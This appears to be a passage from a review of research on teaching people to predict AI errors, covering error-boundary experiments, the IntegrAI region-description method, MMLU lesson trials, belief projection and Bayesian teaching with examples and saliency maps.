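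### Error boundaries that people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what makes an AI's errors easy to learn. They defined an AI's error boundary as the function that gives whether the AI is right in each case, and called it parsimonious if it has a short description. "The AI fails on long scans" is one combination of two conditions, that the document is long and that it is a scan. "The AI fails on long scans and on short French documents" needs two such combinations, so it is less parsimonious.

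An error boundary is non-stochastic if it separates all of the AI's errors from all of its successes. The page-length AI has such a boundary, but the lease-reading AI doesn't, because it gets 10% of the short leases wrong and 40% of the long ones right. Errors can look random to a user even when they aren't. For example, if an AI fails whenever a file has a certain kind of compression, two documents that look identical on the screen may get different results.

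Bansal and colleagues tested these properties in a game on Mechanical Turk. Objects of various shapes, sizes and colours moved along an assembly line, and a simulated AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Accepting Marvin's judgment earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. A "compute" button always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so the only way to make money was to learn when Marvin was wrong.

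Each version of the game had 25 players. The analysis left out the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, so the results describe the more successful learners.

Most players improved with practice, though not always directly. In one player's game, Marvin failed on all small circles. The player first learned to reject small red circles, then small blue ones, and realised that colour was irrelevant only after another expensive mistake.

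Scores were lower when Marvin's errors took two combinations of conditions to describe instead of one, and when the objects had more visible features. But adding a condition to a single combination, such as changing "circles" to "small circles", raised scores, so the length of a rule is only a rough guide to how hard it is to learn. Bansal and colleagues suggest that scores rose because the errors became more specific.

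The researchers also varied how reliably the pattern predicted Marvin's errors. The third column below follows from the payoffs.

| Marvin's error rate on objects that fit the pattern | Marvin's error rate on other objects | Average earnings from accepting on other objects | Players' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | improved |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | improved |
| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | improved, but many were slow to trust Marvin |
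| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | stayed close to 50% correct |

People coped with a pattern that had exceptions, but not with errors on both sides of the boundary. The last version was harder to learn, but it also gave players less reason to try. One mistake cancelled four successes, so a player who gave up on Marvin entirely lost only about a cent per object. The experiment doesn't show how much of the poor result came from the difficulty and how much from the weak incentive.

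A short rule may also be hard to use if people don't notice the feature it depends on. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 45 people work with a program that translated spoken French into English and did worse on passages about sport than on those about science. Participants knew every passage would be about one or the other, yet they found errors related to topic the hardest to learn. They learned much more easily from translations that sounded incomplete or unnatural. The researchers suspect that people don't register the topic of a passage unless someone labels it. This would also help explain why asking for a topic may have made such a difference in the earlier trial with crowd workers.

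### Coverage and error ratio

An AI may have dozens of failure patterns, and a short lesson has room for only a few. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for choosing among them:

> coverage = errors that match the pattern / all errors
>
> error ratio = errors that match the pattern / successes that match the pattern

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors on a set of test questions. Sixty of the questions are about dates, and the AI gets 20 of those wrong. The pattern "questions about dates" has a coverage of 20/100, or 0.2, because it accounts for 20 of the 100 errors. Its error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of correct ones, which is 20/40, or 0.5, so the AI is wrong on one in three of the matching questions.

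A useful pattern scores reasonably well on both measures. A pattern such as "complex problems" might cover most of an AI's errors but also include so many successes that the warning is useless. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5 in their tests, but they note that a much lower ratio could justify a warning in medical diagnosis.

Neither measure accounts for the user's own ability. The table applies both measures to the lease-reading AI, using one lease of each length from 1 to 100 pages. It also shows the best decision for the reader from the earlier example.

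| Length of lease | AI's errors | Coverage | Error ratio | Best decision for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 pages | 3 of 30 | 0.1 | 0.11 | answer alone |
| 31–60 pages | 3 of 30 | 0.1 | 0.11 | use the AI |
| 61–100 pages | 24 of 40 | 0.8 | 1.5 | answer alone |

The measures correctly pick out the long leases as the main failure pattern. But they are identical for the two groups of shorter leases, even though the reader should do the opposite in one group from the other.

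### How IntegrAI finds regions and describes them

The 2023 paper by Mozannar and colleagues introduced IntegrAI, a method that automates most of the work of preparing a lesson. For each case, it needs the correct answer, the AI's answer, the answer a person gave alone, and whether the person used the AI by default. It then looks for regions where one instruction, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would most improve on what people already do.

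As in the researchers' earlier method, a region has a centre and a radius, but the centre doesn't have to be a real case. IntegrAI can also stretch or shrink each dimension of the embedding, so that some differences between cases count more than others. There are far too many possible regions to check one by one, so it searches by making small adjustments that improve the result. Moving a region's sharp edge slightly often changes nothing, so the method temporarily replaces it with a gradual one. The consistency constraint still applies, and regions can't be too small or too large.

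In the earlier comparison of methods for finding regions, done before anyone had tried to teach the regions to people, IntegrAI's instructions led to an error rate of 17.8% on the traffic-light images, against 19.0% for K-means. The two methods tied on the multiple-choice questions.

A language model then describes each region:

1. The model receives short descriptions of 15 cases inside the region and 5 outside it, and writes a summary that distinguishes them.
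2. A program looks for counterexamples: the case outside the region that best fits the summary, and the case inside that fits it worst.
3. The model receives these two cases as well and writes a new summary. The program can repeat the last two steps several times.

In the paper's example, the region contains images of highways at night with no cars. The first summary mentioned highways, night and the weather, but not the absence of cars, because the image captions mentioned cars only when they were present. The program then found an image of a city street at night with many cars, which was outside the region but similar to the summary. After two rounds of changes, the summary described a "clear and uncongested highway during the night".

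The counterexamples seem to help less than this suggests. The researchers tested the method on groups of photographs that all contained a particular object, such as an apple, and compared each summary with the object's name. On a similarity scale where 100 is a perfect match, the summaries scored 67 with no rounds of counterexamples, 66 after five and 68 after ten, differences well within the margin of error. The best existing caption from the group scored 40, so nearly all the benefit came from having a language model write a summary rather than from the counterexamples.

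### Two trials with different results

Mozannar and colleagues taught people about regions that IntegrAI found for two tasks. In the traffic-light task, people had help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used language-model test covering 57 subjects, with GPT-3.5's answers and one-sentence explanations to help them.

For each region, people first attempted a case and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the instruction, the description in words, accuracy figures for people and the AI, and other cases from the region. At the end, they repeated the lessons whose cases they got wrong. Some groups received advice during the test, either in addition to the lessons or instead of them. This advice showed the relevant instruction and description beside each new case. The table gives the percentage of correct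 final answers.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI, no lesson | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after the lesson | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI, after the lesson and with advice | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Person with AI, advice only | 81.4 | 69.8 |

The lesson raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 points compared with using the AI without a lesson (p = 0.04 after correcting for multiple comparisons). People who had taken the lesson also decided faster. The lesson made no difference on the multiple-choice questions.

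Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the second result. GPT-3.5 was much better at the questions than the participants were, and its explanations were convincing. A person who is worse at algebra than the model should still use its algebra answers, even after learning that algebra is one of its weak subjects. On the traffic lights, people and the AI were about equally accurate, so people had more to gain from choosing between their own answers and the AI's.

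The descriptions may also have been too vague. According to one description in the test interface, the AI was often wrong on various topics "such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics". This combines several unrelated patterns, and people in the Marvin game found that kind of error boundary harder to learn.

Everyone in the trials, including the comparison group who took no lesson, first read a card with the AI's overall accuracy and the types of case on which it did unusually well or badly. The trials therefore measured how much the lesson added to the card. If the card already covered the AI's weak subjects, there may have been little left to teach.

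### Why the multiple-choice lesson may have failed

Stringham and colleagues looked for other explanations, starting with the possibility that the model's errors had no patterns worth teaching. They grouped questions by existing labels, using the subjects in MMLU and the 49 school skills in MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 maths problems. They then counted the groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5.

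GPT-3.5 had many failure patterns. All five maths subjects in MMLU qualified, as did two health subjects, which covered 36.7% of its errors on health questions. In MathCAMPS, five skills covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one qualifying skill, which covered 11.2% of its errors. The researchers left out a skill with 0% accuracy as an extreme outlier, although a skill that a model always gets wrong would be ideal to teach.

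The patterns therefore existed, but the automatic methods may not have found them. Stringham and colleagues gave several methods the questions and results without the labels. Another language model, o3-mini, then scored how closely the methods' descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its scores agreed closely with a human judge's.

In the Direct method, GPT-4o received all the questions a model had got wrong and described what they had in common. The Mapper Graphs method grouped similar questions, merged neighbouring groups when that improved the combination of coverage and error ratio, and then used GPT-4o to describe the resulting groups.

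| Questions and model tested | Known patterns | Direct | IntegrAI | Mapper Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS, GPT-4o | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | – |
| MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 3.67 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 | 2.86 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 3.92 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 3.66 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| MMLU maths, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 4.47 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
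| MMLU health, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 3.50 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

IntegrAI's highest score was 3.25, when it could also use the tested model's written reasoning. Descriptions that score 3 often leave out an important part of the pattern. For abstract algebra, for example, IntegrAI described complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning. Direct gave a better description that named field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups, which a student could look for in a question.

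This supports the idea that people learned little because the descriptions were poor. But the highest scores, 4.47 and 4.53, were on MMLU, where every maths subject counted as a failure pattern. A method could do well there by listing those subjects, without distinguishing errors from successes. On the other sets, Direct usually beat IntegrAI by less than a point, and on one it did slightly worse.

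The score also doesn't penalize false alarms. It uses only the best match for each known pattern, so a method can describe patterns that don't exist without lowering its score. A user who learned those patterns would avoid using the AI for questions it could answer.

### Asking people where the AI will fail

Stringham and colleagues also questioned whether team accuracy was the right measure. In their own study, they measured how well people predicted the model's errors, using the MMLU questions and descriptions from the trial where the lesson had failed. Twenty people read 20 questions and said whether they would use the model for each one, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then studied the descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and judged the same questions again.

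Eighteen of the 20 people improved (p = 0.0009). The effect size (the average improvement divided by a measure of how much people vary) was 0.88, above the 0.8 threshold for what psychologists usually call large. Scores rose by 20 percentage points among people without a graduate background in computer science and by 11 among those with one.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how much people would have improved just by considering the questions a second time. Ordinary users might also learn less than the participants, who were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and who could ask about anything unclear. The researchers had first tried crowd workers, but many misunderstood the task or gave nonsensical reasons, even with rewritten instructions.

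Another doubt is that answers were scored by whether they matched the lesson, which is not quite the same as whether they predicted what the model would do. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, so the right answer was "uncertain". No answers to these questions counted as right before the lesson, when nobody had seen the descriptions, but 63% did afterwards. That change alone would raise the average score by about 16 points, so it could account for most of the improvement.

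Results for individual subjects show more clearly what people learned:

| Subject | Right before the lesson | Right after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions name nearly all the subjects on which people's predictions improved, but none of those on which they got worse. People had learned that the model does well on questions related to sociology, and they seem to have applied this to moral scenarios. They predicted failure on 16 of the moral scenarios questions before the lesson and on only 3 afterwards. Many also seem to have treated machine learning and statistics as "questions related to math", on which they had been taught that the model tends to fail.

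In the terms of the earlier example-based method, these people learned a region with too large a radius. A description in words doesn't show exactly where it stops applying, so a lesson may still need examples to mark the boundary. Showing a moral dilemma that the model gets wrong next to a sociology question that it gets right would correct this mistake.

### What team accuracy and error prediction can hide

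Error prediction tests whether people have learned how the AI behaves, while team accuracy tests whether this knowledge improves their answers. In the Marvin game the two are almost the same, because the compute button supplies the right answer whenever a player rejects Marvin's. In real work, people who reject the AI's answer have to come up with their own, which may be no better.

Team accuracy can miss learning for that reason, but it can also rise when people haven't learned to spot errors. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) assigned 225 people to classify hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. Some worked alone, some worked with a simulated AI, and some worked with the AI and also saw a note beside each case that belonged to one of two types the AI did badly on. They might read that the AI was right on only 20% of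 cases of that type.

People who had the AI and the notes were more accurate than people working alone in the review and bird tasks, but not in the satellite image task. The notes helped as intended in the bird task, where people who saw them did better on two easily confused kinds of woodpecker than people who had the AI without notes. In the review task, the improvement came from the cases that had no note. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people relied more on the AI in those cases because they had seen warnings elsewhere. That would be sensible if they assumed that a helpful teacher would have mentioned any other problem. Overall, however, people who had the AI with notes and people who had it without them did not differ significantly in accuracy in any of the three tasks.

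A single accuracy figure can also hide how often people fail to correct the AI's errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI help. Of the kinds of help tested, explanations from a language model produced the highest overall accuracy, 72.5%. With these explanations, people agreed with the AI on 89.2% of the questions it got right but gave the right answer on only 47.5% of those it got wrong.

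People can raise team accuracy by checking everything. In the translation study by Han and colleagues, participants could spend points to replace any machine-translated sentence with a professional translation. A program then answered a question about the passage, and participants earned points if the answer was right. Each version of the task had 15 participants.

| Help provided | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
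|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript of the French | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Suspected errors highlighted | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Highlighting gave the highest accuracy but the lowest score, because people often paid to replace any highlighted sentence, even if the error didn't matter for the question. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that highlighting taught people the most about the translator.

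Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well people predict an AI's errors. If an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, a person who always predicts success scores 90% without knowing anything about its failures. Another person who correctly predicts five of the ten failures but wrongly expects five of the successes to fail also scores 90%, even though they have learned something useful. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting separately how many failures and how many successes people predict correctly.

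Error prediction also doesn't show whether people act on what they know, and the crowd workers in the earlier trial often ignored their own notes. A good trial would therefore measure both error prediction and team accuracy, and have people do some of the task without the AI. If error prediction improves but team accuracy doesn't, the researchers can then check whether people ignored the lesson or couldn't do better than the AI.

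### Patterns in the errors of newer models

Stringham and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) measured how failures have changed by giving 2,000 real prompts from 2023 and 2024 to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The share of responses that failed fell from 41.7% for the original models to under 10%. The mix of failure types stayed much the same, with confident wrong answers and plausible answers to a question the user didn't ask among the most common. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all the responses, including its own, and the comparison covers only single exchanges.

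When a model improves evenly, its failure patterns keep the same coverage, but their error ratios fall. Suppose an update removes three quarters of the lease-reading AI's errors at every lease length. Long leases still account for 80% of its errors, but their error ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.18, well below the 0.5 threshold. The AI is now right on 85% of long leases and 97.5% of the others, so the reader should use it for all of them, and following the old lesson would make the reader less accurate.

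Real models don't improve evenly, and some groups of tasks still have very high error ratios. *FailureScope* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet failed on 77% of a set of tasks chosen to be hard for leading models, and GPT-5.4-nano, a small version of GPT-5.4, failed on 87%. But on a group of word problems about people's ages, the commercial models failed on at most 20%, while smaller open models failed on all of them. A warning about age problems would therefore help users of those open models but mislead users of the commercial ones.

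Several studies from 2026 found errors that a short sentence could describe:

- *VakyArth* (2026) tested four models on indirect meaning in Indian languages. When they were wrong, they chose the literal reading 59.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.
- *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that models predicted later dates for scientific advances than the true ones. The typical error ranged from four months to more than two years, depending on the model.
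- *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) describes a photograph of camphor cubes, which are poisonous, with the question "Can I eat this?" in Tamil. All three leading models that the researchers tested took the cubes for sugar.

These patterns differ in how a person could use them. Someone can recognise an indirect remark or a forecasting question before asking the AI, and then decide whether to rely on the AI. The bias in the forecasts is even more useful, because a person who knows its direction can adjust the answer. The camphor example is harder to turn into a rule, because "the AI misidentifies unfamiliar household items" is too broad and a list of such items would never be complete. *Blind Spots* (2026) studied AI systems working through a computer's command line and found that the most common failures included repeating steps and checking results poorly. A person can look for these failures in the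 AI's work, but can't use them to predict which tasks will go wrong.

Some errors of newer models may have no pattern that users can see. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini the same questions at least 30 times each. They divided the errors into a consistent part, where a model keeps making the same mistake, and a part that varies from one attempt to the next. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their errors that varied. In one family of models, larger versions were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest.

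People could still learn that an AI fails on 40% of one kind of hard question. But they would face errors on both sides of any boundary they drew, as in the version of the Marvin game where choices stayed close to 50% correct. For questions like these, it may be more useful to teach people to ask the same question several times and compare the answers, because errors that vary between attempts will often make the answers disagree.

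## Learners who assume the AI thinks as they do

Before people see any examples of an AI's work, they tend to predict that it will give the answer they would give themselves. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, call this belief projection. It concerns what people think the AI will answer, whereas the prior rule in the deferral model describes when people use the AI.

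People who project their own beliefs onto an AI predict its successes well but its errors poorly. Someone who knows the answers to all 100 questions on a test will expect the AI to get every one right. If it gets 90 right, this person correctly predicts those 90 successes and none of the ten errors. A less knowledgeable person predicts some of the errors, but only those they would make themselves. They believe these wrong answers are right, so predicting them gives no reason to distrust them.

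### What people expect at the start

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) compared people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices with the choices it made on behalf of a user. On average, the predictions were much closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

People also expect an AI to do worse on questions that humans find harder. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice maths questions from an international school test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average adult, and did about as well on questions that people found hard as on those they found easy. Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would get particular questions right, and another 222 to predict the same for a randomly chosen person. Both groups expected worse results on harder questions, though expectations for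 ChatGPT fell only about half as steeply.

Dreyfuss and Raux describe this with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

> perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

They also assume that people think a single level of ability lies behind all of an AI's maths answers. Under these assumptions, people take a failure on an easy question as a sign of low ability and a success on a hard question as a sign of high ability. As expected, when participants learned how ChatGPT had done on another question, they lowered their estimates more if it had failed an easy question and raised them more if it had answered a hard one correctly. Neither adjustment made sense for this model, because how hard people found a question had almost no connection with whether the model got it right. The model dates from 2023, but a user of a newer one could make the same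 mistake if they saw it explain a difficult clause in a lease and assumed it would get the tenant's name right.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. People also overestimated AI systems relative to themselves. Belief projection alone would not produce this overestimate, because someone who expects the AI to answer exactly as they would should expect it to do equally well.

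People generalise only to a limited extent. Vafa and colleagues found that for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, a model's answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may think of maths and physics as related abilities, but not maths and literature. Failures also affect expectations more than successes do. A program trained on the judgments in the Vafa study gave an average probability of 0.46 that a wrong answer would change someone's belief about another question, and 0.32 for a right answer.

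That program could serve as a learner model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.81 at predicting which beliefs would change, against 0.60 for a version that was given only whether the earlier answer was right. Unlike most learner models, it is based on data about how people generalise about AI. But it covers only one example at a time, so a teacher would have to guess how several examples combine.

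Experience does not always correct these expectations. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people made 60 choices between giving a maths problem to a human or to an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while the human was right 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. For about half the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers, and for the rest it was a neutral "black box". At the end, 34% of the first group gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% of the second. The share who chose the best policy was 55% in the first group and 73% in the second (p = 0.046). The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but changing how the AI was presented seems to have improved people's choices somewhat, as teaching would.

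### Bayesian teaching

A teacher who knows what people believe at the start can look for examples that will change it. In Bayesian teaching, the teacher assumes that the learner revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, and picks each possible teaching set in proportion to the probability that this learner would then give to the target belief:

> P_T(D | θ) = P_L(θ | D) × P(D) / [sum over all possible sets D′ of P_L(θ | D′) × P(D′)]

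Here θ is the target belief and D is a teaching set. P_T(D | θ) is the probability that the teacher picks D, and P_L(θ | D) is the probability the learner assigns to θ after seeing D. P(D) is any preference the teacher has for some sets regardless of what they teach, such as a preference for short ones. The sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user of the document AI is considering two beliefs about when it fails. The first is that the AI reads documents as the user does, and so fails mainly on those the user might misread. The second, which is true, is that it fails on most documents over 60 pages. The user initially gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The teacher can show one of three examples and has no other preference among them.

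| Example | Probability of this result if the AI reads as the user does | Probability if it has a page limit | User's belief in the page limit afterwards | Chance that the teacher picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a clear 20-page document | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 16% |
| Failure on a clear 80-page document | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 56% |
| Failure on a faint 80-page document | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 27% |

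For the second example, the user's new belief is 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 0.69. The three beliefs in the fourth column add up to 1.23, and 0.69 is 56% of that. The user learns less from the faint document because they might have misread it too. To correct belief projection, a teacher needs to show errors that the learner would not have made.

No number of examples can rule out the wrong belief here, because both beliefs allow for exceptions, so the teacher cannot look for the smallest set that does. A second clear failure would raise the user's belief from 0.69 to 0.95, and a third to 0.99. The formula ranks the possible sets but does not determine how many examples to show, so the teacher has to fix the number or build a preference for small sets into P(D).

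A Bayesian teacher also doesn't always pick the best set of examples. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, raise the learner's probability to a power α. As α grows, the teacher settles on the best set, and when α is 0, the teacher is equally likely to pick any set of true examples. They argue that spreading the choice across several sets is safer when the teacher may be wrong about the learner.

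### A trial with an image classifier

Yang and colleagues asked 631 workers on Mechanical Turk to predict how a neural network would label photographs. For each of 150 photographs, workers chose between two labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole". The network was right on 50 photographs and wrong on 100. When it was wrong, the two options were the true label and the label the network chose. Workers never found out whether their predictions were correct.

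The 15 versions of the task differed in the help they gave. Some showed two example photographs of each category. "Helpful" examples gave the learner model more than an 80% chance of predicting the network's label. For the "random" examples, the researchers spread this chance evenly between 0 and 100% rather than drawing photographs purely at random, so many were misleading. Some versions also had saliency maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that most influenced the network.

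The main comparison was between 76 people who saw no explanations and 66 who saw both helpful examples and saliency maps. The first row of the table is hypothetical.

| | Correct predictions when the network was right | Correct predictions when it was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows every label and always projects | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| No explanations | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
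| Helpful examples and saliency maps | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

People who saw no explanations predicted the network's output much better when the network was right than when it was wrong, as expected if they projected their own beliefs onto it. Explanations narrowed this difference and improved predictions overall (p < 0.0001).

However, much of this improvement could be general suspicion of the network. Without explanations, people expected the true label on 85% of the photographs the network got right and 67% of those it got wrong. With explanations, they expected it on 79% and 56%. Without explanations, the odds of expecting the true label were 2.8 times as high for the network's successes as for its errors. With explanations, they were 2.9 times as high, so by that measure people hardly became better at telling errors from successes. A sentence such as "this network is wrong on most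 of these photographs" might have worked about as well, but no group received one.

Suspicion also improved people's predictions because the network was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. If it had been right on 90% of them and people had reacted in the same way, they would have predicted 80% of its labels without explanations and 75% with them. If people react this way, the explanations help only when the network is wrong more than about 36% of the time.

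With saliency maps, people's odds of correctly predicting the network's output rose by about half when the network was wrong, but fell by over 40% when it was right. Compared with the "random" examples, helpful examples doubled the odds when the network was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong, which is when people needed the most help.

A likely reason is that the learner model did not include belief projection. It used nearly the same network as the AI, started with no preference between the two labels, and learned the categories from four photographs, so it could reproduce the network's confusion of a barn with a flagpole. A person who recognises the barn already knows the right answer and will still know it after seeing two pictures of flagpoles. The learner model's estimates of how helpful a set of examples would be matched people's results when the network was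 right, but had no significant relation to them when the network was wrong (p = 0.89).

Examples helped most when the network was right and the categories were unfamiliar, such as two similar breeds of terrier. People may have learned from these examples what the breeds look like, and then predicted the network's answer better because they knew the right one. If so, they learned how to do the task but little about the AI.

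In a second study, 74 people saw 67 photographs, each with its category and two pairs of examples, and judged which pair had influenced the AI more. They chose the helpful pair over a misleading one 64% of the time, but over a pair drawn at random only 53% of the time. The main trial may therefore overstate how much selection adds, because it compared helpful examples with a mixture that included misleading ones, not with random draws alone. But people may learn from an example without realising that it is useful.

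### Explaining diagnoses to radiologists

*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applied Bayesian teaching to an AI that checks X-rays for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The AI was right about 90% of the time. For each X-ray, the teacher searched 10,000 sets of four examples for one that would lead a learner model to the AI's diagnosis. Every set had one correct diagnosis of pneumothorax, one correct all-clear, one false alarm and one missed case.

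Seven radiology residents and a medical student diagnosed each X-ray themselves, studied the examples with their saliency maps, looked at the AI's map for the original X-ray, and predicted the AI's diagnosis. On average, they predicted correctly for six of eight X-rays. The AI misdiagnosed four of the eight, so someone who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and always assumed the AI agreed would have scored four.

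The examples may have had little to do with this. Nobody made predictions without explanations, so there is no baseline. The saliency map also displayed the AI's estimate, pixel by pixel, of the chance of pneumothorax, so a bright patch nearly revealed the diagnosis. Participants then decided whether to certify the AI for similar cases, once with maps alone and once with maps and examples. They certified it on 72% of the X-rays it got right and 39% of those it got wrong, with no reliable difference between the two rounds. With eight participants, though, the study could have detected only a large difference.

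### Predicting how people interpret a saliency map

Since saliency maps can both help and mislead, a teacher needs to know how people interpret them. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people compare the AI's map with the one they would draw themselves to justify each possible label:

> P(c | e, x) is proportional to P(c | x) × e^(−λ × (1 − s))

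Belief projection enters through P(c | x), the probability a person assigns, before seeing a map, to the AI labeling photograph x as c. In P(c | e, x), e is the AI's map, but on the right side of the equation e is the mathematical constant. The number s is the similarity between the AI's map and the person's own map for c, and λ sets how quickly a mismatch reduces belief in that label. If the AI's map highlights a weathervane and ignores the rest of the barn, it resembles the person's map for "flagpole" more than their map for "barn".

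The researchers tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which the network had labelled wrongly. One group of 41 people predicted the network's labels without maps, and another group of 46 predicted them with maps. Other groups outlined the parts of each photograph that mattered for each label. Without maps, people expected the network to give the true label 73% of the time. Maps raised the share of correct predictions by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered it by about 3 when the network was right.

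Across the photographs, the theory's predictions correlated with people's at 0.86. Part of that match comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers measured directly, but comparing the maps made the theory's predictions significantly more accurate (p = 0.006). The AI's map made people's predictions worse on 33 of the 89 photographs. A teacher could use the theory to leave such maps out, though someone would first have to collect drawings for every photograph.

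### Examples that a teacher chose and examples that came up at random

The trusting learners described earlier treat a teacher's choice of examples as evidence. In the model by Shafto and colleagues, such a learner reasons as follows:

> P(h | d) is proportional to P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

P(h) is the learner's starting belief in hypothesis h, and P_teacher(d | h) is the chance that a helpful teacher would choose the examples d if h were true. A learner who thinks the examples are random replaces P_teacher with the chance of drawing them at random. The teacher also anticipates how the learner will reason, so the teacher's and learner's probabilities are each recalculated from the other's until neither changes.

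Shafto and colleagues tested this on 73 students with a game about a rectangle hidden on a board. The students who taught usually placed points inside the rectangle near its corners and outside it close to its edges. This fits Khan and colleagues' prediction for cases with no irrelevant features, since position is the only feature of a point on this board.

Two points in opposite corners identify a rectangle only for a learner who knows that a teacher chose them. Random points could just as well lie in the middle of a larger rectangle. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside a rectangle drew it with the points near the corners, while students who picked their own points to test did not. These results fit the model, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of that belief because the two groups also saw different points.

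### Lessons with many failures

A lesson about an AI's weaknesses needs many examples of failures, which are rare in ordinary use. Suppose an AI that processes documents is right 90% of the time, and the teacher shows five successes and five failures. Four of the failures and one of the successes are on long documents. A user who takes these for a random sample will conclude that the AI fails on half of all documents and on four out of five long ones.

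A user who knows that the teacher always shows five of each learns nothing about the overall error rate from that split, because it would be the same for any AI. But if someone tells this user that the overall rate is 10%, they can work out the rate for long documents. Assuming the examples are typical of the AI's successes and failures, it is

> (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

The 0.8 is the share of failures that are on long documents, and the 0.2 is the share of successes that are on long documents. The AI is therefore right on 69% of long documents, while the first user thinks it is right on 20%. If each user working alone would be right on 60% of long documents, both should use the AI, but the first user won't, despite having correctly learned where the AI is weakest.

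One remedy is to tell people how the teacher chose the examples and how often the AI fails overall, but this may not be enough because stated accuracy figures can lose their influence.

The kind of failure matters as well as the number. The failures that best correct belief projection are those a person would not make, but these can also do the most damage to general trust. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a parenting advice chatbot whose answers are mostly very useful. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but some were more reasonable than others. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one, which is a more reasonable mistake than recommending a brand of baby food. People who saw the less reasonable mistakes lowered their estimates of Dewey's performance by 80% more than those who saw the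 more reasonable ones. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group.

In the worked example of Bayesian teaching, the AI's failure on a clear 80-page document was the best example to show because the user was choosing between only two beliefs. A real user might instead conclude that the AI is bad at reading documents of any length. A teacher could help prevent this by also showing the AI succeeding on short documents that people find difficult.

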